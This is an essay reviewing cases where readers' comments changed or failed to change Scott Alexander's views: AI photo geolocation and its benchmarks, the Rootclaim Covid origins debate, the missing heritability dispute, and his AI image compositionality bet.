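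Kang was roughly right about the system. Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023), in *PIGEON*, describe one that began as a class project. They trained it on 400,000 Street View images from 100,000 places. It beat one of the world's leading professionals in all six games they played, and in other games it outperformed even players in the top 0.01%. The paper doesn't name the professional, though Kang presumably meant Rainbolt. The paper appeared in July 2023, a year later than he said, although the class project came earlier.

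PIGEON specialised in Street View images, whereas most of Alexander's pictures were personal snapshots. But Haas and colleagues also trained a second model on more than four million images from Flickr and Wikipedia. Half of its guesses fell within about 330 km of the true location on one large set of Flickr photographs, and within about 380 km on another. A specialised system could already locate ordinary photographs fairly well, which supports Kang's main point.

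One reader's test also seemed to support him. When the reader uploaded landscapes to o3 without a question, it began trying to locate them about 30% of the time, sometimes mentioning GeoGuessr. The reader took this as a sign of special training. Another replied that naming the place is a natural response to a picture without instructions.

Alexander wrote that he hadn't thought of Kang's explanation "but it makes sense!" He allowed that o3's performance might reflect training at GeoGuessr rather than general intelligence. But he saw a reason to doubt this. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did almost as well as the reasoning models on another test, DeepGuessr, and he expected OpenAI to have given them less of the later training that might include such games. *Learning to Wander* (2026) also puts GPT-4o and o3 among the strong performers on its own test.

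This is a fair reply to the claim that OpenAI trained o3 on GeoGuessr, but not to Kang's wider argument. Alexander called GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 "base models", but that term usually means models that have had only their initial training, and both had been trained further. They had also learned from huge numbers of web images, many with captions that name the place. A model can become very good at locating photographs that way without playing GeoGuessr. The skill would then be a by-product of general training, but it would still depend more on knowledge than on a new way of thinking. Several readers compared the skill to that of Sherlock Holmes, who could tell from the mud on a man's trousers which part of London he had walked through.

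### Did Piper's prompt help?

Alexander had used Piper's prompt because she told him that it improved o3's results considerably. Readers in the thread asked for a comparison with and without it, and Sean Goedecke published one in 2026, in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*. He ran o3 twice on 200 images from three public collections, once with Piper's prompt and once with a basic one. The median error was 83 km with the basic prompt and 102 km with Piper's. Almost the same number of guesses fell within 25 km in the two runs (58 and 59), but more fell within 100 km with the basic prompt (109) than with Piper's (99).

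Piper built the prompt by asking o3, after each mistake, how it could have avoided the error, then adding its answer. Goedecke thinks people can easily fool themselves this way, because a model that is already good at a task will keep doing well and they will credit the prompt. The gap is too small to show that the prompt does harm, but a test of 200 images would probably have revealed a large benefit. Goedecke's result also removes one of Alexander's reasons for discounting Patterson's match.

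Commenters on Hacker News worried that these public images might have been in o3's training data. Goedecke answered that o3 would then have done better, but that isn't certain, because models don't retain everything they are trained on. He also argued, more convincingly, that the comparison between prompts would hold anyway, because both prompts were tested on the same images.

### How well do current models locate photographs?

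On Goedecke's images, the newer models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had median errors of 163 km and 157 km, nearly twice o3's.

The best results come from Anthropic's strongest models. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* reported a test in which models had to locate 6,000 Flickr photographs without web searches or other tools. Claude Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 km and placed almost a quarter of the photographs within 1 km. The median error was 47 km for Mythos 5, 181 km for Opus 5 and 385 km for the Chinese model Kimi K3. Results were similar for photographs from after the models' training, so memorization is unlikely to explain them.

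Anthropic describes this as approaching superhuman, citing a median of 151 km for GeoGuessr's top division. The comparison is rough because that figure comes from the *PIGEON* games, which used Street View scenes and grew harder with each round.

*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with experts on 42 rounds from GeoGuessr world finals. Claude Opus 4.8 did best of 23 models, averaging 4,352 points out of 5,000, while the better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770. Those scores correspond to errors of about 207 km and 70 km. The finalists had one minute and a map, while the models had no map but could take up to 40 steps to look around. Many models also lost points by not answering in some rounds. Claude Fable 5 ran out of steps in 15 of the 42 rounds, and Opus 4.8's average rose to 4,646 when the researchers stopped it from moving along the street.

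At Georgia Tech, the best model located 90% of the images correctly, and a team of top players located 96%. Radu Casapu, the reigning world champion and a member of that team, thinks perhaps only a handful of players can still beat the best models.

AI models became better than most people at working out where a photo was taken some time ago. *GeoAgent* (Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,200 Street View locations in 100 cities. Gemini 3.0 Flash had a median error of 5 km, against 996 km for six volunteers of beginner to intermediate skill. But Mukherjee and colleagues also found a severe gap in the models' performance between developed and developing regions, much as Torches Together had suspected after o3 mistook Kyrgyzstan for Colorado.

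## When have readers changed Alexander's mind?

In response to a reader, Alexander may correct a fact, become more or less confident in a conclusion, or reverse it. Correcting a fact is the smallest concession, because his conclusion often still holds. When he accepted that special training might explain o3's skill with photographs, he became less sure what the skill meant for AI in general, but he still thought it remarkable.

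Two highlights posts, on the origin of Covid and on heritability, contain many corrections, but Alexander didn't reverse his position in either. The one large change in his confidence came from watching a debate before he wrote the Covid posts. Among these cases, he reversed himself only once, outside the series, about a bet on AI that he had wrongly announced he had won.

### The $100,000 debate about Covid

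Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, runs Rootclaim, a project that tries to settle disputed questions by putting a number on every piece of evidence. He offered to bet $100,000 on any of its conclusions, including that Covid had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. Peter Miller, a programmer who commented on Alexander's blog, accepted. Miller argued that the virus had passed to people from an animal (zoonosis) at the city's Huanan seafood market. After 15 hours of debate, both judges decided for Miller.

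Alexander, who had received $1,000 for holding the stakes, reviewed the debate in March 2024 in Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*. He wrote that he had been "close to 50-50 before the debate" and was now "90-10 in favor of zoonosis", so a reader did change his mind, though through a debate rather than a comment.

Rootclaim uses Bayesian reasoning, which starts with the odds between two hypotheses and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Alexander moved from even odds to 9 to 1, which corresponds to a combined likelihood ratio of nine.

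Multiplying likelihood ratios can quickly produce extreme odds. Starting from even odds, five pieces of evidence with a ratio of ten each give 100,000 to 1. If each ratio should have been three, the odds are only 243 to 1. The pieces must also be independent. If all five follow from a single fact, they should count once, and the odds are 10 to 1.

During the debate, Miller showed a slide that multiplied about twenty factors and put the chance of a lab leak at 1 in 5×10²⁵. Alexander called it "just awful". His example used two odd features of the part of the virus that helps it enter human cells. If scientists had a 1 in 10 chance of choosing one and a 1 in 20 chance of choosing the other, multiplying gives a 1 in 200 chance of choosing both. But scientists who make one odd choice may be more likely to make another. If half of those who chose the first would also choose the second, the chance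 of both is 1 in 20.

Wilf also objected that Miller's figures didn't allow for the chance that the arguments behind them were wrong. For example, Miller had put the chance that a leaked virus would first appear at the market at 1 in 10,000, because about that share of Wuhan's residents worked there. Wilf had made his own figures less extreme to allow for such errors, and he thought the judges had compared them with Miller's unadjusted ones. The judges replied that they hadn't relied on the calculations alone.

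Alexander agreed with Wilf's principle but pointed out that too much caution also leads to absurd results. Someone could list 100 things that might stop the sun from rising tomorrow and cautiously give each a 1% chance. Multiplying the 99% chances of avoiding each one leaves only a 37% chance of sunrise.

Emails from Wilf changed Alexander's arithmetic. He had started with a ratio of 10,000 for the market evidence. He divided it by four, because the market offered perhaps a quarter of the opportunities for an animal virus to reach people in Wuhan, and then by five, because Wilf disagreed so strongly, which left 500. His final calculation gave zoonosis 95%. But an earlier version, which contained errors, had given 99.999%, and he had planned to ignore it and go on believing about 90%. Since his belief didn't come from the calculation, correcting the calculation could do little to change it.

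### What the lab-leak comments changed

In April, Alexander answered readers and debaters in *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*. Rootclaim mainly objected that the case for zoonosis depended entirely on the market evidence. Without it, Rootclaim calculated, Alexander's own figures would give a 94% chance of a lab leak. Wilf argued that this evidence was weak because several later outbreaks, in places that had been free of Covid, also began at seafood markets. No one thought animals had started those outbreaks, so Wilf concluded that something else about markets must encourage clusters.

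Alexander replied that investigators had traced most of these outbreaks to imported frozen food or migrant workers. That could happen only once Covid was spreading elsewhere, so it couldn't explain the first outbreak. This answers Wilf's comparison, but Alexander's conclusion still depended heavily on one uncertain number, the market ratio. By his own figures, cutting it from 500 to about 26 would have returned him to even odds.

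A reader called GStew, who favoured zoonosis, worried that the surviving evidence would be biased if China had hidden whatever pointed to the laboratory. Alexander answered that officials had also hidden evidence about the market, for example by denying that it sold raccoon dogs, which can carry the virus. Bias in both directions is less worrying than bias in one, but the two biases may not cancel out.

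The comments also led to corrections. Alexander had reported Miller as saying that a pet cat couldn't possibly catch Covid, which made the pseudonymous writer Gwern doubt Miller's reliability. Alexander found that he had misquoted Miller, who had said that cats very rarely die of Covid.

Another reader, quiet_NaN, accused Miller of debating in bad faith by giving extreme odds. Alexander took the blame. Wilf had also given extreme odds in the debate, 700 million to one for a lab leak, to show what the figures implied without any allowance for human error, and Miller had made his slide in response. Before Alexander published his review, Wilf asked him to use more moderate figures from Rootclaim's site, and Alexander agreed. Miller had no such figures and didn't ask for a change, so he alone looked unreasonable. Alexander wrote that this "was unfair to Peter".

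This correction affected an argument as well as Miller's reputation. Alexander had found that six people's estimates spanned 23 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which he called "fatal" to Rootclaim's hope of resolving disagreements. Most of that range came from comparing Miller's joke with Wilf's considered answer. Alexander had noted in the review that without Miller's estimate, the range was about seven orders of magnitude, which is much smaller but still a serious problem for the method.

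Alexander left one objection about method unanswered. In March he praised an "excellent Bayesian analysis favoring lab leak" by Michael Weissman, a physicist. In April he admitted he hadn't responded to it because it was 25,000 words long and full of calculus, and he was "lazy and scared and bad". He did answer a separate paper by Weissman on whether doctors had looked for early cases mainly around the market.

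Alexander ended the highlights post with "For now, I'm still at 90-10 zoonosis." That may be reasonable, since many of the comments repeated points from the debate that he had already taken into account. But a figure as round as 90-10 can't show small changes, and he didn't say which comments had moved him in either direction.

### Missing heritability

A trait's heritability is the share of the differences between people that genetic differences account for. In *Missing Heritability* (June 2025), Alexander asked why methods of measuring heritability disagree. Twin studies estimate that how far people get in school is about 40% heritable. The best DNA-based score predicts only about 17% of the differences, and much of that doesn't reflect direct effects of genes.

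A newer method, sib-regression, compares pairs of siblings who share more DNA with pairs who share less. If genes matter a lot for a trait, the pairs who share more DNA should be more alike in that trait. The method estimated the heritability of educational attainment at 40% in Iceland but 14% in Britain.

Alexander concluded that the estimates from twins, adoptees and family trees were "mostly right". He thought researchers had tested the assumptions behind these estimates well and that the estimates "all converge on similar results", whereas the newer methods gave conflicting results. He also listed several puzzles he couldn't explain.

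A week later, he published *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*, which opens with a long exchange with Sasha Gusev, a geneticist and leading critic of twin studies. Gusev thought twin studies count some joint effects of genes and homes as effects of genes alone. He gave the example of a peanut allergy that develops only in people who have a certain mutation and grow up in a certain kind of home. Identical twins share both, so they always match. Fraternal twins share the home but share the mutation only half the time, so their correlation is half as strong. Twin studies estimate heritability by doubling the difference between the two correlations, which here gives 100%. Among unrelated people, who grow up in different homes, the mutation predicts the allergy much less well.

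Alexander replied with observations that didn't seem to fit Gusev's theory. If the theory were right, adoption studies should produce lower figures than twin studies, because adopted children grow up in different homes from their biological parents, but the figures are similar. DNA scores should also work better when researchers compare siblings from the same home, but they work worse. These are good replies because they test the theory against evidence Gusev hadn't used to build it.

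Vinay Tummarakota, another reader, questioned the adoption evidence. People tend to marry partners who resemble them, which makes adoption studies overstate heritability and twin studies understate it. The two methods might therefore agree only because their errors run in opposite directions. Alexander answered that most such biases were too small to matter much. But in the original essay he had called this one "real and important" for twin studies and said that correcting for it raises their estimate for educational attainment from about 40% to 50%. Tummarakota didn't know whether the two methods' estimates would still agree after a full correction, and Alexander didn't calculate it.

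Alexander also stood by his criticism of the psychologist Eric Turkheimer. He had accused Turkheimer of misstating what a low figure for direct genetic effects implies, or at least of encouraging readers who misunderstood it. Turkheimer replied that he had said clearly which measure he meant. Alexander quoted the disputed passage again and left readers to decide.

### Corrections that stopped short of the conclusion

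Alexander was more willing to accept corrections to particular facts. Jorgen Harris pointed out that a tweet in the essay gave the wrong figure for adopted men whose biological parents had at least three criminal convictions. These men made up 4% of the adoptees, not 1%, and accounted for 30% of the convictions. A reader called E0 corrected a thought experiment about parents who are clones of each other. Their fraternal twins would not share all their genes, because each twin could inherit a different copy of a gene from the same parent. Alexander edited the essay.

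The most important correction came from IAmChalzz on Reddit, who noticed that Alexander had confused standard errors with confidence intervals. Alexander called this "a frank error on my part". The Icelandic estimate of 40% has a standard error of 15 percentage points. Treating that as a confidence interval gives a range of 25% to 55%, which excludes the British figure of 14%. But a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the correct range is about 11% to 69%, which includes the British figure.

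Alexander had used such disagreements as a reason to trust the newer methods less. He said he had "weakly edited this out" but hadn't rewritten the essay as he would have written it without the mistake. In the edited version on Astral Codex Ten, he still says that the Icelandic and British figures conflict and still takes comfort in the newer methods' inconsistency.

Gusev also challenged the claim that twin studies agree. He cited one paper whose three groups of twins implied a heritability for IQ of 0.36 in the United States, 0.98 in Sweden and 0.24 in Denmark. Alexander called this "a comparatively minor point" and linked to a reply elsewhere. It deserved more space, because he had preferred twin studies partly for their consistency. Gusev's figures and the standard-error mistake both weaken that reason, but not his other arguments for twin studies.

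Alexander welcomed some comments that made his position easier to defend. One reader argued that studies that found few interactions between genes had tested only for very simple ones. Andy B, who works in genomics, explained that the usual sequencing technology reads DNA in short fragments and misses large or complicated variations. Alexander called the first comment "a great point" and the second "helpful", and asked statistical geneticists whether they agreed with Andy B. If either comment is right, genetic influences that the newer methods overlook could account for some of the missing heritability.

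The highlights post reports no change in Alexander's conclusion. Later in 2025, he sounded less confident in Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* than he had in June. The post discussed a new study of 347,630 British people, in which DNA, including rare variants, accounted for 88% of the heritability that the researchers estimated from family relationships. Supporters of the twin studies saw this as proof that the missing genes exist. Their critics noted that the family estimates were only about 60% as high as those from twins. Alexander wrote that "nobody's won, nothing has been resolved". He didn't describe this as a drop in confidence, and if it was one, the new study is a more likely cause than the comments.

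### The image bet

In June 2022, Alexander made a bet with a commenter called Vitor about AI-generated pictures. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image model, was bad at compositionality, meaning it could draw the things in a request but often combined them wrongly. If asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected such problems to disappear with "a few months of future research".

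Vitor thought this naive. He believed a model would need an internal picture of the world to solve the problem, and he suspected this was as hard as creating human-level AI. He also reminded Alexander of a prediction from 2020 that language models would by now be several orders of magnitude larger.

They agreed to test the best available image model on 1 June 2025 with five prompts, generating ten pictures for each. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. The prompts asked for:

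- a stained-glass library scene in which a raven perches on a woman's shoulder and carries a key in its beak
- an oil painting of a cat in a top hat, watched by a man in a factory
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama whose tail has a bell on it
- a 3D render of a fox with lipstick on, held by an astronaut in space
- pixel art of a cathedral interior, where a farmer holds a red basketball

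Gwern would judge any disagreement.

Three months later, Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He thought Google's Imagen had got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. Imagen would not generate people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. He wrote that the result made him more certain that larger models and ordinary progress could sometimes solve very difficult problems.

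Readers objected that the pictures didn't meet the terms. Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI models, asked ten of its raters to check the pictures. Most accepted the cat. They split evenly on the best llama, whose bell looked to some like a globe. None thought any of the robots looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs were more orange than red.

Surge AI also showed raters the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess what the prompts had been. No one mentioned a farmer, a cathedral or a bell on the llama's tail. This suggests that Alexander could have misjudged the pictures in good faith because he knew what they were supposed to contain. He withdrew his claim and agreed to wait until 2025.

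Others also expected an early win. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 forecasters put the chance at 90%, with Surge AI's Edwin Chen as the judge, but no model won that year. Alexander gives the later scores in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

| Date | Model | Correct prompts | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
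| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5, later 1 of 5 | Alexander, then Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that he had won |

The scoring was still partly subjective. A reader who tested Imagen 3 in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave it four out of five. Alexander gave a related set of pictures three, which would have been enough to win, but he couldn't reach Chen to confirm the score and let the bet run to its deadline. By the deadline, the judge's strictness hardly mattered because ChatGPT 4o had produced all five scenes on the first try, although Gwern had to allow for a yellow tint before calling the basketball red.

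### Does a bet settle more than a highlights post?

Alexander and Vitor had written down the terms of their bet and chosen a judge in advance, so readers could compare the pictures with the terms and show that Alexander had claimed victory too soon. He had agreed to no such test for his heritability argument, so when he admitted the standard-error mistake, he was not obliged to work out how much of the argument still held. But a highlights post, unlike a bet, can cover reasons as well as results. Gusev could explain how twin studies might go wrong, and readers could see which of his points Alexander answered.

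A bet also settles only what is in its terms. Alexander first predicted that the problem would go away within months, but the bet gave him three years. By Surge AI's count, the best model it tested was still failing after 19 months. He won the money even though his original forecast was too optimistic.

Alexander and Gary Marcus still disagreed about what the result showed. Alexander took it as support for his view that "real understanding" is pattern-matching at a deeper level. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had a strong case for winning the bet itself but disputed that AI had mastered compositionality. Alexander had reported that ChatGPT 4o failed a harder prompt involving a fox, a raven, a basketball and a newspaper headline. He expected better planning to fix this and offered to bet on it.

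Some disputes are also hard to turn into a bet, because no future event is sure to decide them. Wilf and Miller paid judges to decide theirs, but the verdict didn't persuade Wilf. By the end of the debate, Rootclaim had raised its probability of a lab leak. Alexander wrote in the lab-leak highlights post that he was negotiating a six-figure bet on the question, but he warned that most such bets fall through when the two sides try to agree on what would decide them.

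Heritability might suit a bet better, because new studies keep producing estimates. Gusev told Alexander that he would change his mind about IQ if a large study using relatedness disequilibrium regression, which extends sib-regression to other relatives, found a heritability of 0.9 and others replicated the result. Alexander had asked in his original essay how long people should wait for geneticists to find the missing genes before deciding that they had misunderstood something more basic, but he didn't set a date.
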